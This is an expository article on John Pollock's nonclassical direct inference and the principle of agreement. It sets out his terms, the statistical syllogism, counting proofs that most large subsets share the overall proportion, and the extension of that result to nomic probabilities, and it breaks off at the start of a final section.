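# Pollock's Nonclassical Direct Inference and the Principle of Agreement

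## What direct inference is, and the terms Pollock uses

Direct inference is reasoning from a general rate in a class to the probability of a particular case in that class, or to the rate in a narrower class. An insurer reasons this way when it sets a young man's premium from the accident record of young men in general. John Pollock (1940–2009), a philosopher at the University of Arizona, defended a rule about narrower classes that holds until further information overrides it. If a share r of the Bs are A, and we know nothing else relevant, it is reasonable to expect that the same share of the Bs that are also C are A. Pollock called this step nonclassical direct inference.

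In his standard example, from *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock (2007) supposes that a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland has a .07 probability of having a car accident in the course of a year. Most people would expect the same probability for those drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha, but the ordinary mathematics of probability does not support this.

Suppose that 7,000 of 100,000 such drivers have an accident and 500 have a girlfriend named Martha. The accident rate among those 500 could be anything from zero, if none of them are among the 7,000, to 100%, if all of them are. Pollock (2011), in *Reasoning defeasibly about probabilities*, states generally that unless r is 0 or 1, the probability of A among things that are both B and C can take any value from 0 to 1. Knowing the size of the narrower group can shrink the range. If half of all the drivers had a girlfriend named Martha,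 at most 14% of that half could have accidents, because 14% of half the drivers makes up the whole 7%. The axioms would still allow any rate from 0 to 14% without favoring .07, so keeping that figure requires a further rule.

Pollock treats the case as an instance of what he calls the problem of sparse probability knowledge. People know few probabilities, and they can rarely derive the others they need from the axioms. If P has probability .7 and Q has probability .6, the axioms imply only that the probability of "P and Q" is between .3 and .6. Storing every probability in advance is not feasible either. A complete list for 300 simple propositions, which Pollock considers far too few to describe many real problems, would need 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. He cites estimates of 10<sup>80</sup> to 10<sup>85</sup> for the number of elementary particles in the universe. In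 practice, people who work with probabilities fill the gaps, often apologetically, by assuming that factors are independent when they see no connection between them. Assuming that having an accident and having a girlfriend named Martha are independent among Maryland drivers means expecting .07 for the narrower group, which is also what Pollock's rule gives.

### Kinds and individuals

The figure of .07 is about a kind of driver, not any particular driver, and it has the same logical form as a relative frequency. Pollock calls such a probability indefinite and writes it in lower case, as prob(A/B) = .07, or as prob(Ax/Bx) when he wants to show the variable. The property after the slash is the reference property, which fixes the class in which one takes the rate. A definite probability attaches to a single proposition, such as the proposition that Tom will have an accident this year, and Pollock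 writes it in capitals, as PROB(P).

New information can change a definite probability without changing the indefinite one. In another of Pollock's examples, the probability that a Xian (a fictional Chinese car) has defective door locks is .09. A mechanic then inspects one Xian and finds that its lock is broken. The definite probability that this car has a defective lock becomes 1, while the indefinite probability for Xians in general stays at .09. In the 2011 article, Pollock kept both concepts but renamed indefinite probabilities "generic" and definite ones "singular." He explains in a footnote that he had taken the word "indefinite" from Jackson and Pargetter (1973) and had never liked it.

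Many theorists today begin with definite probabilities, which they understand as a person's degrees of belief. Pollock begins with indefinite probabilities because he thinks statistical investigation gives us knowledge of that sort. But decisions usually depend on facts about individuals. For example, the owner of a Xian wants to know about the locks on that car. A theory that begins with probabilities about kinds of things therefore needs a way to infer probabilities about individual cases.

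Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, pioneered the theory of direct inference in a book published in German in 1935 and in English in 1949. To find the probability that a particular thing a is F, he takes the rate of F in the narrowest class G for which two things are known: that a belongs to G, and the rate of F in G. Suppose an insurer has accident rates for all Maryland drivers, for the men among them, and for the twenty-year-old men. Tom belongs to all three classes, so Reichenbach would use the rate for twenty-year-old men, the narrowest class.

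Tom's girlfriend, as it happens, is Martha. He therefore belongs to a class that is narrower still, but nobody has compiled its accident rate, and the recipe passes over it. Whoever follows the recipe is in effect treating the name as if it made no difference. Pollock turns that unspoken step into a rule of its own, and he distinguishes two forms of direct inference accordingly:

- Classical direct inference goes from a class to an individual. Its premises are that prob(A/B) = r and that a is a B, and its conclusion is that the definite probability of a being A is r.
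- Nonclassical direct inference goes from a class to a narrower class. Its premise is that prob(A/B) = r, and its conclusion is that prob(A/B and C) = r.

Pollock treats nonclassical direct inference as basic and derives the classical form, about individuals, from it.

### Nomic probability

An account of indefinite probability has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. Pollock therefore rejects the simplest account, on which prob(A/B) is the proportion of actual Bs that are A. If someone flips a fair coin once and then destroys it, the probability of heads on a flip of that coin is .5, but the actual frequency of heads is either 1 or 0.

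Pollock's account uses nomic probability, where "nomic" means "having to do with laws of nature". In *The theory of nomic probability*, Pollock says it is meant to be the kind of probability that figures in statistical laws. A physically possible world is one compatible with all the laws of physics. A physically possible B is a pair ⟨w, x⟩, where w is such a world and x is an object that has the property B in w. A later, shorter version of Pollock's *Probable Probabilities* explains that pairs are used because the same object can be a B in one world and not in another. For example, Tom drives in Maryland in this world but never learns to drive in some other possible world. The nomic probability prob(A/B) is the proportion of physically possible Bs that are A. A property C is a subproperty of B if physical law guarantees that every C is a B, in which case every pair for C is also a pair for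 B.

The word "proportion" needs care here. For a finite set Y, the proportion of Y that lies in X is a matter of counting:

ρ(X, Y) = (number of members of Y that are also in X) ÷ (number of members of Y).

The sets of physically possible Bs are infinite, however, since infinitely many possible worlds contain Bs, and dividing one infinite count by another gives no answer. Pollock does not define ρ, the proportion function, for infinite sets. He postulates that a suitable function exists and lays down conditions on it. It must agree with counting on finite sets, and it must obey the standard axioms for conditional probability. Beyond these, the 2007 manuscript adds three principles, all of them provable for finite sets, and assumes that they still hold for infinite ones:

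- The finite set principle equates proportions among the N-membered subsets of a set with proportions among the ways of drawing N distinct members from it.
- The projection principle says that if a proportion lies between p and q in every one of a family of cases, it also lies between p and q when one pools the cases. Half of the whole numbers from 0 to 5 are even, as are 4/7 of those from 0 to 6 and half of those from 0 to 7. Pooling the three lists gives 11/21, which falls between 1/2 and 4/7.
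- The crossproduct principle says that the proportion of pairs in C × D that also lie in A × B is the proportion of C that lies in A multiplied by the proportion of D that lies in B.

Pollock considers these assumptions fairly conservative. They do not identify a unique proportion function, and he doubts that anyone could identify the right one without already relying on prob. So the possible-worlds account determines how nomic probabilities behave, but their values still have to come from statistics. A reader who doubts that an infinite collection of possible drivers has proportions will disagree with Pollock here. That doubt does not affect the counting theorem behind his default rule, because the theorem concerns only finite sets.

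Pollock takes the two-place conditional probability prob(A/B) as primitive, as Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi had done before him. Textbooks instead define the conditional probability of P given Q as a ratio, PROB(P and Q) ÷ PROB(Q). Indefinite probabilities cannot be defined this way because each one already has a reference property. A rate of accidents, for example, must be taken within some class.

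The ratio definition gives no value when Q has probability 0, but prob(A/B and C) can have a definite value even when C makes up a proportion 0 of the Bs. For example, the probability that a real number is irrational is plausibly 1, but among the rational numbers it is 0. So the exception for r = 0 and r = 1 in the driver example holds only when the narrower class makes up a nonzero proportion of the wider one. A probability of 1 in Pollock's sense is also compatible with infinitely many counterexamples.

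### The statistical syllogism and defeaters

Pollock needs one principle of reasoning to get from probabilities to beliefs, and he calls it the statistical syllogism. The essay *Defeasible Reasoning* introduces it with the example of a person who drops her keys. Things usually fall when someone lets go of them, so she confidently expects the keys to fall. Her reasoning is defeasible, which means that it makes her belief reasonable even though the belief does not follow deductively from the generalization, and she might have to give it up if she learned more.

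In its exact form, the statistical syllogism is the principle that if A is projectible with respect to B and r is greater than 0.5, then "c is a B, and prob(A/B) is at least r" is a defeasible reason to believe that c is A. The higher r is, the stronger the reason. The conclusion is a plain belief about c, whereas the conclusion of classical direct inference is a probability. For example, since 93% of drivers like Tom do not have an accident in a year, the statistical syllogism yields the belief that he will not have one this year, while classical direct inference yields a probability of .07 that he will.

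The projectibility condition comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on induction. It is needed because without it one could match any sensible application of the syllogism with a contrived one that leads to the contrary conclusion. Pollock admits that no one has a good analysis of what makes a property projectible.

A defeater is information that withdraws the support a defeasible reason gave to its conclusion. Pollock recognizes two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. In his example, someone reads in the newspaper that the President is visiting Guatemala and believes it, because reports of that sort in that sort of newspaper tend to be true. If she then sees the President on live television in Washington, she has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion false. If she instead discovers that the reporter invents his stories, she has an undercutting defeater.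 The report is then no longer a reason to think the President is in Guatemala, though he may well be there.

The discovery about the reporter also illustrates what Pollock calls subproperty defeat. The report belongs to a more specific kind, newspaper reports by that reporter, which are less likely to be true than newspaper reports in general. In symbols, learning that c is also H undercuts the inference to "c is A" if prob(A/B and H) is lower than prob(A/B), provided that H too is projectible. In his 1990 book, Pollock argued for other defeaters of the syllogism as well, but by 2007 he had concluded that subproperty defeat is the only basic kind and that the others follow from it.

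The syllogism supports nonclassical direct inference because Pollock applies it to classes instead of to things like keys and newspaper reports. His principle of agreement is the theorem that nearly all large subsets of a large set contain about the same proportion of A's as the whole set. If nearly all narrower classes of Maryland drivers have about the same rate as Maryland drivers overall, the syllogism gives a defeasible reason to think that the drivers whose girlfriend is Martha do too. This step requires "having about the same rate as the wider class" to be projectible, which Pollock assumes without argument.

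### Where the idea appears

Pollock developed the theory over almost three decades. In *A theory of direct inference* (*Theory and Decision*, 1983), he proposed exact versions of Reichenbach's principles. *Foundations for direct inference*, published in the same journal a year later, introduced the nonclassical form. It used somewhat different terminology and contained a restricted version of the principle of agreement. Pollock then built a full theory of induction and direct inference on the statistical syllogism in his book *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (1990), and summarized much of it in *Synthese* in 1992.

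Pollock returned to the subject in 2007 with a more general theorem that includes the principle of agreement as one of many cases. The list of works on his website, *Publications* (2013), records a talk on the new results at the Pacific Division meeting of the American Philosophical Association that April. The long manuscript *Probable Probabilities*, with proofs, is dated 9 May 2007, and he deposited it in the PhilSci Archive, an online repository for philosophy of science, on 19 June.

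Pollock died in 2009. *Synthese* received *Reasoning defeasibly about probabilities* on 4 December of that year, accepted it in May 2010 and published it online on 21 January 2011. The article omits the proofs and refers readers to the longer version on his website.

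## The principle of agreement: most large subsets share the overall proportion

Let B be a finite set with n members, of which a share r are A. The share of As in a small subset of B can be anything from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the principle of agreement is the theorem that when n is large, nearly all subsets of B have a share of As close to r.

Suppose, for example, that 7,000 of the 100,000 Maryland drivers have an accident. More than 99% of the possible groups of 500 drivers then have an accident rate between 4% and 10%. Larger groups match the overall rate of 7% much more closely, and more than 99.9% of the possible groups of 50,000 have a rate between 6.7% and 7.3%. These figures come from counting groups, and we cannot learn from counting alone whether the drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha are a typical group.

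### Pollock's two versions

To prove the theorem, Pollock needs exact meanings for "close" and "nearly all." He defines them with two positive numbers, which can be as small as the reader likes. The tolerance δ is the largest difference from r that still counts as agreement, and ε is the largest acceptable share of exceptions. If δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, for instance, at least 99.9% of the subsets must come within one percentage point of r.

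Pollock also places the sets inside a larger finite set U and writes X, Y and Z for the sets corresponding to A, B and C. In the driver example, U could be the residents of Maryland, X the people who have an accident, Y the twenty-year-old male drivers, and Z the people whose girlfriend is named Martha. As before, ρ(X, Y) is the proportion of Y that lies in X.

His Finite Principle of Agreement is about the overlap of Y and Z, which is the set of drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha. One first chooses δ, ε, the rate r, and three more proportions a, b and c. Then there is a threshold N such that the following holds for every U with more than N members. Consider all the ways of choosing X, Y and Z from U that satisfy four conditions:

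- ρ(X, Y) = r, so the known rate is r.
- ρ(X, U) = a, ρ(Y, U) = b and ρ(Z, U) = c, so each set takes up a fixed proportion of U.

In at least a proportion 1 − ε of these choices, the share of X in the overlap of Y and Z is within δ of r.

The other version, which Pollock labels II, adds the condition that Z is a subset of Y. Under this version, ρ(X, Z) is within δ of r in at least a proportion 1 − ε of the choices. Pollock describes the two versions as equivalent and the second as often more useful. They are connected because, if Y is fixed and Z ranges over the subsets of U of a given size, every k-member subset of Y is the overlap of Y and Z equally often. The overlaps of each size are therefore distributed like subsets chosen directly from Y. When U is large, nearly all of the overlaps are large too.

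Because c is a proportion, Z grows with U. If c is 0.1, Z has 100 members when U has 1,000, and 100,000 members when U has a million. The theorem would be false if Z kept the same small number of members however large U became. Pollock's wording allows c = 0, but the theorem requires c to be greater than 0, because an empty Z has no proportion to compare with r.

Finite sets also have whole numbers of members, which restricts the possible proportions. Exactly three tenths of Y can be in X only if the size of Y is a multiple of ten, and no finite set can have an irrational proportion of its members in X. In the shorter version of the manuscript, Pollock therefore limits his theorems to what he calls finitely unbounded constraints, which one can satisfy in as many ways as one likes by choosing a suitable size for U, and so he states direct inference there only for rational values of r. He thought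 that taking limits would extend the results to irrational values, but he did not pursue it.

### A proof by counting

The simple form has an elementary proof, which begins with the subsets of a single size k. B has (n choose k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) subsets with k members. To build one with exactly x As, one picks x of the rn As and k − x of the other members, so there are (rn choose x) × (n − rn choose k − x) such subsets. Dividing this number by (n choose k) gives the proportion of k-member subsets that have exactly x As. These proportions form the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn without replacement.

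The average share of As across the k-member subsets of B is exactly r for every k. Each member of B belongs to a proportion k/n of these subsets, so a subset contains on average rn × k/n = rk of the As, and dividing by k gives r.

Individual subsets differ from this average. Their variance, which is the average squared distance from r, is

r(1 − r)/k × (n − k)/(n − 1).

This formula can be derived by writing the number of As in a subset as a sum of rn terms, one for each A, where a term is 1 if that A is in the subset and 0 if not. Each term has variance (k/n)(1 − k/n). Any two terms have a small negative covariance, −k(n − k)/(n²(n − 1)), because a subset that contains one A has less room for each of the others. Adding the rn variances and the rn(rn − 1) covariances, then dividing by k² to convert the number of As into a share of the subset, gives the formula.

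The first factor, r(1 − r)/k, is the variance for drawing k members one at a time and putting each back before drawing the next. The second factor corrects for not putting them back. It is 1 when k = 1 and falls to 0 when k = n, because the only subset with n members is B itself.

A small variance limits the number of exceptions. Every subset whose share differs from r by more than δ has a squared distance greater than δ². If these exceptions made up more than variance/δ² of the total, the average squared distance would exceed the variance, which is impossible. Since r(1 − r) is at most 1/4, the share of exceptions among the k-member subsets is at most 1/(4kδ²). For any fixed δ, this goes to 0 as k grows.

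Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a bound that shrinks much faster. By this inequality, the share of exceptions is at most 2exp(−2kδ²), where exp(y) means e to the power y. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for k shows how large a subset has to be:

k = ln(2/ε)/(2δ²).

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, k is about 38,000. The formula doesn't contain n or r, so this many members is enough whatever the size of B or the rate. The formula also gives a threshold N for the version of Pollock's theorem in which Z lies inside Y. Z has at least 38,000 members once U has 38,000/c members, which is 380,000 if Z is a tenth of U.

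### How large most subsets are

The bound depends on k, so it remains to show that most subsets of a large set are large. This follows from a simpler theorem that Pollock calls the Finite Indifference Principle. For every δ and ε above 0 there is an N such that, if U has more than N members, at least a proportion 1 − ε of its subsets contain a proportion of U's members within δ of 1/2.

Pollock (2009), in *Probabilities for AI*, introduces the theorem with a question he had also used in the 2007 manuscript. Someone is about to select a subset of a set of 10,000,000 objects and asks roughly how many members it will have. Most people would protest that the number could be anything from 0 to 10,000,000. Pollock replies that "approximately 5,000,000" is almost certainly right, because 99% of the subsets have a size within .08% of 5,000,000, or 4,000 members on either side. More precisely, about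 98.9% of the subsets fall within this margin.

This is because there are far more ways to choose about half of the objects than to choose any very different number. A set of four objects has one subset with no members and one with all four, but six with two members. The difference grows rapidly with the size of the set. Pollock proves this by comparing the number of subsets with n/2 members to the number with n/2 + m members. The ratio of the two numbers is a product of m fractions, each at least 1 + 2m/n. When n = 1,000, subsets with 500 members therefore outnumber subsets with 550 members by at least 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117, to 1. When n = 10,000, subsets with 5,000 members outnumber those with 5,500 by at least 1.1<sup>500</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, to 1. Pollock says the graph of these numbers becomes "needle-like" as n increases.

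The two results together prove the simple form of the principle of agreement. At most a fraction exp(−n/8) of the subsets of B have fewer than n/4 members. Among the rest, k is at least n/4, so by Hoeffding's inequality the share of exceptions is at most 2exp(−nδ²/2). Both bounds go to 0 as n grows. If n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, their sum is less than 1 in 100,000.

Most subsets are much larger than n/4. For a typical subset, k is close to n/2, and the variance formula gives approximately r(1 − r)/n. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from r, so it is about √(r(1 − r)/n). With r = 0.3, it is about 0.0145 if B has 1,000 members and about 0.00145 if B has 100,000.

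### An example with 1,000 members

Let B have 1,000 members, 300 of which are A, and count a subset as agreeing with B if its share of As is from 0.25 to 0.35. The hypergeometric distribution gives these results:

| Members in the subset (k) | Average share of As | Standard deviation of the share | Proportion of subsets within 0.05 of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.458 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.144 | 0.27 |
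| 100 | 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.9996 |

No subset with one member agrees with B, because its share of As is either 0 or 1. A subset with ten members agrees only if it contains exactly three As, and 27% of them do. A subset with 500 members agrees if it contains 125 to 175 As, and only about 4 in 10,000 do not.

The share of subsets that agree with B does not rise steadily when the subsets are very small. About 44% of three-member subsets agree, a higher share than for ten-member subsets, because one A out of three is 0.333, which is close enough to the proportion in B. Hoeffding's inequality is also of little use for small subsets. For k = 100 its bound on the share of exceptions is greater than 1, which rules out nothing, and for k = 500 the bound is 0.16, while the true share is about 0.0004. The inequality is useful for large subsets, where it guarantees that exceptions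 become rare very quickly.

More than 99.9% of B's roughly 10<sup>301</sup> subsets of all sizes agree with B, meaning that their share of As is within 0.05 of 0.3. The exceptions still number more than 10<sup>297</sup>.

The second column of the table is the same in every row, while the last column goes from 0 to nearly 1. So subsets can have the right share on average without any particular subset being likely to have it. For example, if one of three people is left-handed, the one-person groups have left-handed shares of 1, 0 and 0, and the pairs have shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Both sets of shares average 1/3, but none of the six groups is itself one third left-handed. Someone who needs an estimate that is correct on average can use r for a subset of any size, but nearly all subsets are close to r only when they are large.

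Whether C counts as large depends mainly on how many members it has, and much less on what fraction of B they make up. If B had a million members instead of 1,000, about 99% of its 500-member subsets would still be within 0.05 of the overall rate. Small subsets do not agree more often when B is larger. If B had a billion members, 27% of its ten-member subsets would agree, the same as in the table. The simple form of the principle holds for large B because nearly all the subsets of a large set have many members.

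### Pollock's own proof

Pollock uses a more general method that also proves many related theorems. The 2007 manuscript applies it in detail to a theorem about independence, but the method is easier to follow for the simple form of agreement.

The method starts by dividing B into cells. The sets A and C split B into four: members that are in both, in A only, in C only, and in neither. Let x be the number in both. If the sizes of A and C are rn and k, the four cells have these sizes:

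- in both A and C: x
- in A only: rn − x
- in C only: k − x
- in neither: n − rn − k + x

Now count the ways of dividing n things into cells of sizes x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>j</sub>. One chooses the members of the first cell, then the members of the second cell from what remains, and so on. Multiplying the numbers of choices and cancelling gives

n!/(x<sub>1</sub>! × … × x<sub>j</sub>!).

The most common value of x is the one that makes this number largest and the product of the factorials in the denominator smallest.

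To find it, Pollock looks for the point at which adding 1 to x no longer changes the number of ways. Raising x by 1 makes two of the cells larger by one member and the other two smaller by one, so it multiplies the number of ways by

(rn − x)(k − x) / ((x + 1)(n − rn − k + x + 1)).

The number of ways rises while this ratio is above 1 and falls once it is below 1. For large sets the added 1s are negligible, so the peak is where (rn − x)(k − x) = x(n − rn − k + x). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves xn = rnk, or x = rk. So at the peak, the share of C that is A is r.

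Pollock next shows that the peak gets narrower without limit as n grows. He compares the number of ways at the peak with the number when x is some fixed fraction of n away from it. He replaces the factorials with Stirling's formula, which approximates n! by √(2πn) × (n/e)<sup>n</sup>. Nearly everything cancels, and for large n the ratio of the first number to the second is approximately g<sup>n</sup>, where g does not depend on n. If p<sub>i</sub> is the proportion of B in cell i at the peak, and q<sub>i</sub> is the proportion after the move, then g is the product of the terms (q<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>q<sub>i</sub></sup>.

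The argument now needs g to be greater than 1, because only then does g<sup>n</sup> grow without limit. Pollock proves this in a lemma he calls the Partition Principle. He uses the fact that a weighted geometric mean is smaller than the corresponding arithmetic mean unless all the numbers are equal. The quantity 1/g is the geometric mean of the ratios p<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub> with weights q<sub>i</sub>. Their arithmetic mean with the same weights is the sum of the p<sub>i</sub>, which is 1. So 1/g is less than 1, and g is greater than 1.

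For the set with r = 0.3, let C be half of B. At the peak, the four cells take up 15%, 15%, 35% and 35% of B. If the share of As in C rises to 0.35, they take up 17.5%, 12.5%, 32.5% and 37.5%. For these figures g is only about 1.006, but the arrangements at the peak outnumber those with a share of 0.35 by about 390 to 1 when n = 1,000, and by nearly 10<sup>26</sup> to 1 when n = 10,000.

Pollock treats the proof as complete once this ratio goes to infinity. A strict proof must also add up the arrangements for every value of x outside the tolerance. There are at most n + 1 such values, and each accounts for exponentially fewer arrangements than the peak, so their total also becomes negligible.

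To prove the independence theorem, Pollock divides U by three sets into eight cells, which leaves two unknown numbers to solve for. He finds that if a share r of Z is in X and a share s of Z is in Y, then in nearly all cases about r × s of Z is in both. This is closely tied to agreement, because if accidents were independent of the girlfriend's name, 35 of the 500 drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha would have accidents, which is 7%, the same share as among all the drivers.

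The same steps work for other problems in which the known facts are linear equations about proportions. Pollock's generalization, the Probable Proportions Theorem, covers any finite list of finitely unbounded constraints of this kind. For any given proportion, it is close to a single value in nearly all the arrangements that satisfy the constraints, provided there are enough such arrangements. The principle of agreement is the case in which the constraints fix the proportion of A in B and make C a subset of B.

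Finding the value means solving a set of simultaneous equations like the one for x. Pollock reports in *Probabilities for AI* that the commercial algebra programs Mathematica and Maple were not effective at this, so he wrote a LISP program that solves the equations where it can and prints a readable proof. Some sets of equations have no formula for the solution, but one can still compute the value numerically.

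## From a count of finite sets to a rule about unknown probabilities

The principle of agreement is a theorem about finite sets, and its proof uses nothing beyond counting. The default rule is about nomic probabilities, which are proportions in infinite sets of possible things. Pollock gets from the theorem to the rule by way of four claims:

1. In a large enough finite set, consider all the ways of choosing A, B and C such that C lies inside B and a share r of B is in A. In nearly all of them, the share of As in C is close to r.
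2. In an infinite set, the share of As in C is close to r in a proportion 1 of these choices.
3. If C is a subproperty of B and prob(A/B) = r, the probability is 1 that prob(A/C) is close to r.
4. If C is a subproperty of B and prob(A/B) = r, it is reasonable by default to expect that prob(A/C) = r.

In the first three claims, "close to r" means within any chosen tolerance δ. The fourth claim drops the tolerance.

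### Large samples from an infinite set

To get from finite to infinite sets, Pollock first proves what he calls the Law of Large Numbers for Proportions. Suppose a share p of an infinite set B is in A. Then nearly all large finite subsets of B have a share of As close to p. More exactly, for every δ and ε above 0 there is an N such that at least a proportion 1 − ε of the finite subsets of B with N or more members have a share of As within δ of p.

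The proof relies on the three assumptions that Pollock adds to the usual axioms. To see how they work, let B be the infinite set of physically possible Maryland drivers, 7% of whom have an accident, and suppose we want the proportion of its three-member subsets that contain exactly two drivers who have an accident.

The finite set principle turns this into a problem about drawing three different drivers one after another. Two drivers with accidents and one without can be drawn in three orders.

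By the crossproduct principle, the proportion for each order is the product of the proportions for the individual drivers. Sequences of two drivers with accidents followed by one without make up .07 × .07 × .93, or about .0046, of all sequences of three drivers. The other two orders have the same proportion, so about 1.4% of the three-member subsets contain exactly two drivers with accidents.

For subsets with N members, the same reasoning shows that the proportion with exactly x As is

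N!/(x!(N − x)!) × p<sup>x</sup>(1 − p)<sup>N − x</sup>.

This is the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. When N is large, the share of As is close to p in nearly all subsets, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound on the exceptions as it does for finite sets. At least 99.9% of the 38,000-member subsets of this infinite set therefore have an accident rate between 6% and 8%.

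The proportion of subsets that agree is at least 1 − ε for every size from N up, so by the projection principle it is also at least 1 − ε for all these sizes together.

The proof leaves out one detail. The finite set principle counts only sequences of different drivers, but the crossproduct principle also counts sequences in which the same driver comes up twice. Pollock passes over this without comment, though his assumptions do imply that it makes no difference. Let b be any member of B, and let F be a subset of B that contains b and n − 1 other members. By the multiplication axiom for conditional probabilities,

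ρ({b}, B) = ρ(F, B) × ρ({b}, F) ≤ 1/n.

Since n can be arbitrarily large, ρ({b}, B) is 0. So whichever driver comes up first, the proportion of second draws that repeat that driver is 0, and by the projection principle the proportion across all first draws is also 0.

Ordinary laws of large numbers assume that the draws are independent. Pollock says his law does not need this assumption, though he reports often hearing the objection that the crossproduct principle implicitly assumes independence.

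### Carrying the finite result over

Let U be an infinite set, and consider the ways of choosing A, B and C from U that fit the known facts. Let s be the proportion of these choices in which the share of As in C is within δ of r. To establish the second claim, Pollock has to show that s is 1. He looks at large finite subsets of U, which he writes as U*, and at the ways of choosing A, B and C from within each U*. His argument combines two statements:

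- By the law of large numbers, the proportion of choices that agree with r is close to s in nearly every large U*.
- By the finite theorem, this proportion is at least 1 − ε in every U* above a certain size.

Both statements hold for every ε above 0, so s must be 1. For the second statement, the 2007 manuscript cites the projection principle, while the shorter version cites a fourth assumption called universality, by which ρ(B, A) = 1 whenever A is a subset of B. Universality adds nothing new, because Pollock already lists the same condition among his standard axioms.

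The statement about s is less secure, because it does not follow from the law of large numbers as Pollock states it. The law is about samples from a collection, and s is a proportion of the choices of sets from U, so the relevant sample would be a finite list of those choices, most of them involving infinite sets. But Pollock samples the members of U and then considers every choice of sets from within the sample. Those sets are all finite, and each makes up a proportion 0 of U, so these choices are not a sample of the ones that s describes.

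One more assumption is enough to repair the argument for the simple form of agreement, in which A and B are fixed and C can be any subset of B. We assume that proportions stay the same when we treat each C as a pair, the part inside a finite set B* and the part outside it. The crossproduct principle then implies that each subset of B* is the inside part of C in the same proportion of cases. By the finite theorem, nearly all of these subsets have a share of As close to r when B* is large. By the law of large numbers, the inside part of C nearly always has about the same share of As as C itself. So nearly every C has a share of As close to r.

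The added assumption resembles the finite set principle, which equates sets with sequences, but it is not on Pollock's list. His full theorem also fixes the proportions of U that A, B and C take up, and extending that version to probabilities would require further assumptions.

Someone who distrusts proportions in infinite sets could also use only the finite theorem. More than 99% of the groups of 500 that can be drawn from 100,000 actual drivers have an accident rate between 4% and 10%. The statistical syllogism, applied directly to this fact, gives a default reason to think that the 500 drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha have a rate in that range. This argument covers only actual frequencies, and its margin of three percentage points depends on the size of the group. Pollock needs infinite sets because he wants a conclusion about nomic probability, with a margin as small as one likes.

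### From sets to properties, and then to a default

The third claim is about properties instead of sets. In the 2007 manuscript, Pollock says that any given property has infinitely many physically possible instances unless it is "extraordinarily contrived." Later, Pollock assumes this of every property consistent with the laws of nature. He also treats two properties as one if the laws guarantee that exactly the same things have them. Each subproperty of B then corresponds to one subset of the physically possible Bs. For the two counts to match, every such subset must also correspond to a property, including subsets that nobody could describe.

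With sets replaced by properties, the result is that for every δ above 0,

prob(prob(A/C) is within δ of r / C is a subproperty of B, and prob(A/B) = r) = 1.

The inner probabilities are about drivers, and the outer one is about properties that drivers can have. Pollock calls such results principles of probable probabilities.

Pollock's full statement of the principle also specifies prob(A/U), prob(B/U) and prob(C/U), where U is now a property that includes A, B and C. An insurer is unlikely to know what proportion of drivers have a girlfriend named Martha. But the outer probability is 1 whatever these values are, as long as prob(C/U) is above 0, so by the projection principle it is also 1 when they are unknown.

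Pollock reaches the default rule by applying the statistical syllogism to this outer probability. He applies it to three properties taken together: having an accident, being a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, and being such a driver with a girlfriend named Martha. These fit the description after the slash, with r = .07. Since nearly all properties that fit it agree to within .01, the syllogism gives a default reason to believe that the accident rate for the last group is between .06 and .08. For a tolerance of .001, it gives a reason to believe that the rate is between .069 and .071, and so on for every smaller tolerance. Pollock concludes that the rate is .07.

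Pollock sums up the four claims as saying that the *expectable value* of prob(A/C) is r. Other theorems about finite sets lead to other expectable values in the same way. For example, nearly all subsets of a large set contain about half of its members, so if we know nothing about F and G, the expectable value of prob(F/G) is .5. Pollock thinks this principle is only occasionally useful, because people usually ask about a rate when they already suspect some connection between F and G, but it applies when someone is about to pick one of two essentially identical balls. If n properties exclude one another and together cover G, the expectable probability of each, given G, is 1/n.

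Pollock also proves a general version, the Expectable Probabilities Principle. It applies to any finite list of linear constraints, which are equations that give the value of a probability or relate several probabilities by addition and subtraction. Let P and Q be any properties built with "and," "or" and "not" from the properties in the list. If the list is consistent with the probability axioms, there is a number r such that, for every δ above 0, the probability that prob(P/Q) is within δ of r, given the constraints, is 1. Any consistent list therefore fixes an expectable value for prob(P/Q), even when the axioms alone would allow many values. In the later version, Pollock also limits this principle to finitely unbounded constraints. He thought in 2007 that it could probably be extended to linear inequalities, such as "the rate is below .1," or even to nonlinear constraints.

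### Infinitely many exceptions

The outer probability is 1, but the rule can still fail for infinitely many properties. Suppose 90% of the drivers own the car they drive and have an accident rate of .06, while the other 10% have a rate of .16. The overall rate is then .07. By the principle of agreement, nearly all large groups made up only of owners have a rate close to .06, so they are exceptions to the expected rate of .07.

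There are many such groups, but they are a tiny part of the total. With 1,000 drivers, 2<sup>900</sup> of the 2<sup>1000</sup> possible groups contain only owners, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Pollock notes that, in general, if a share g of N things belong to G, the proportion of subsets that lie wholly in G is 1/2<sup>(1 − g)N</sup>. As N grows, this proportion goes to 0 while the number of such subsets grows without limit. An infinite set can therefore have infinitely many exceptions that together make up a proportion 0 of the cases.

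Pollock's conditional probabilities do not have to be ratios, so they have definite values even within these exceptional cases. Among subproperties of "driver who owns his car," the probability of a rate close to .06 is 1 and that of a rate close to .07 is 0. This is why learning the owners' rate overrides the default for any narrower group of owners.

In *Probabilities for AI*, Pollock explains that some exceptions are unavoidable because some statistical laws are basic, meaning that no one could predict them from other probabilities. If it is a basic law that prob(A/B and C) = s, and s differs from prob(A/B), then the default rule gives the wrong answer for C. It will also give the wrong answer for "C and D" for most further properties D, since prob(A/B and C and D) will tend to be s as well. A single basic law can therefore produce infinitely many exceptions, although someone who knows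 the law can predict most of them.

### "Within δ of r" and "exactly r"

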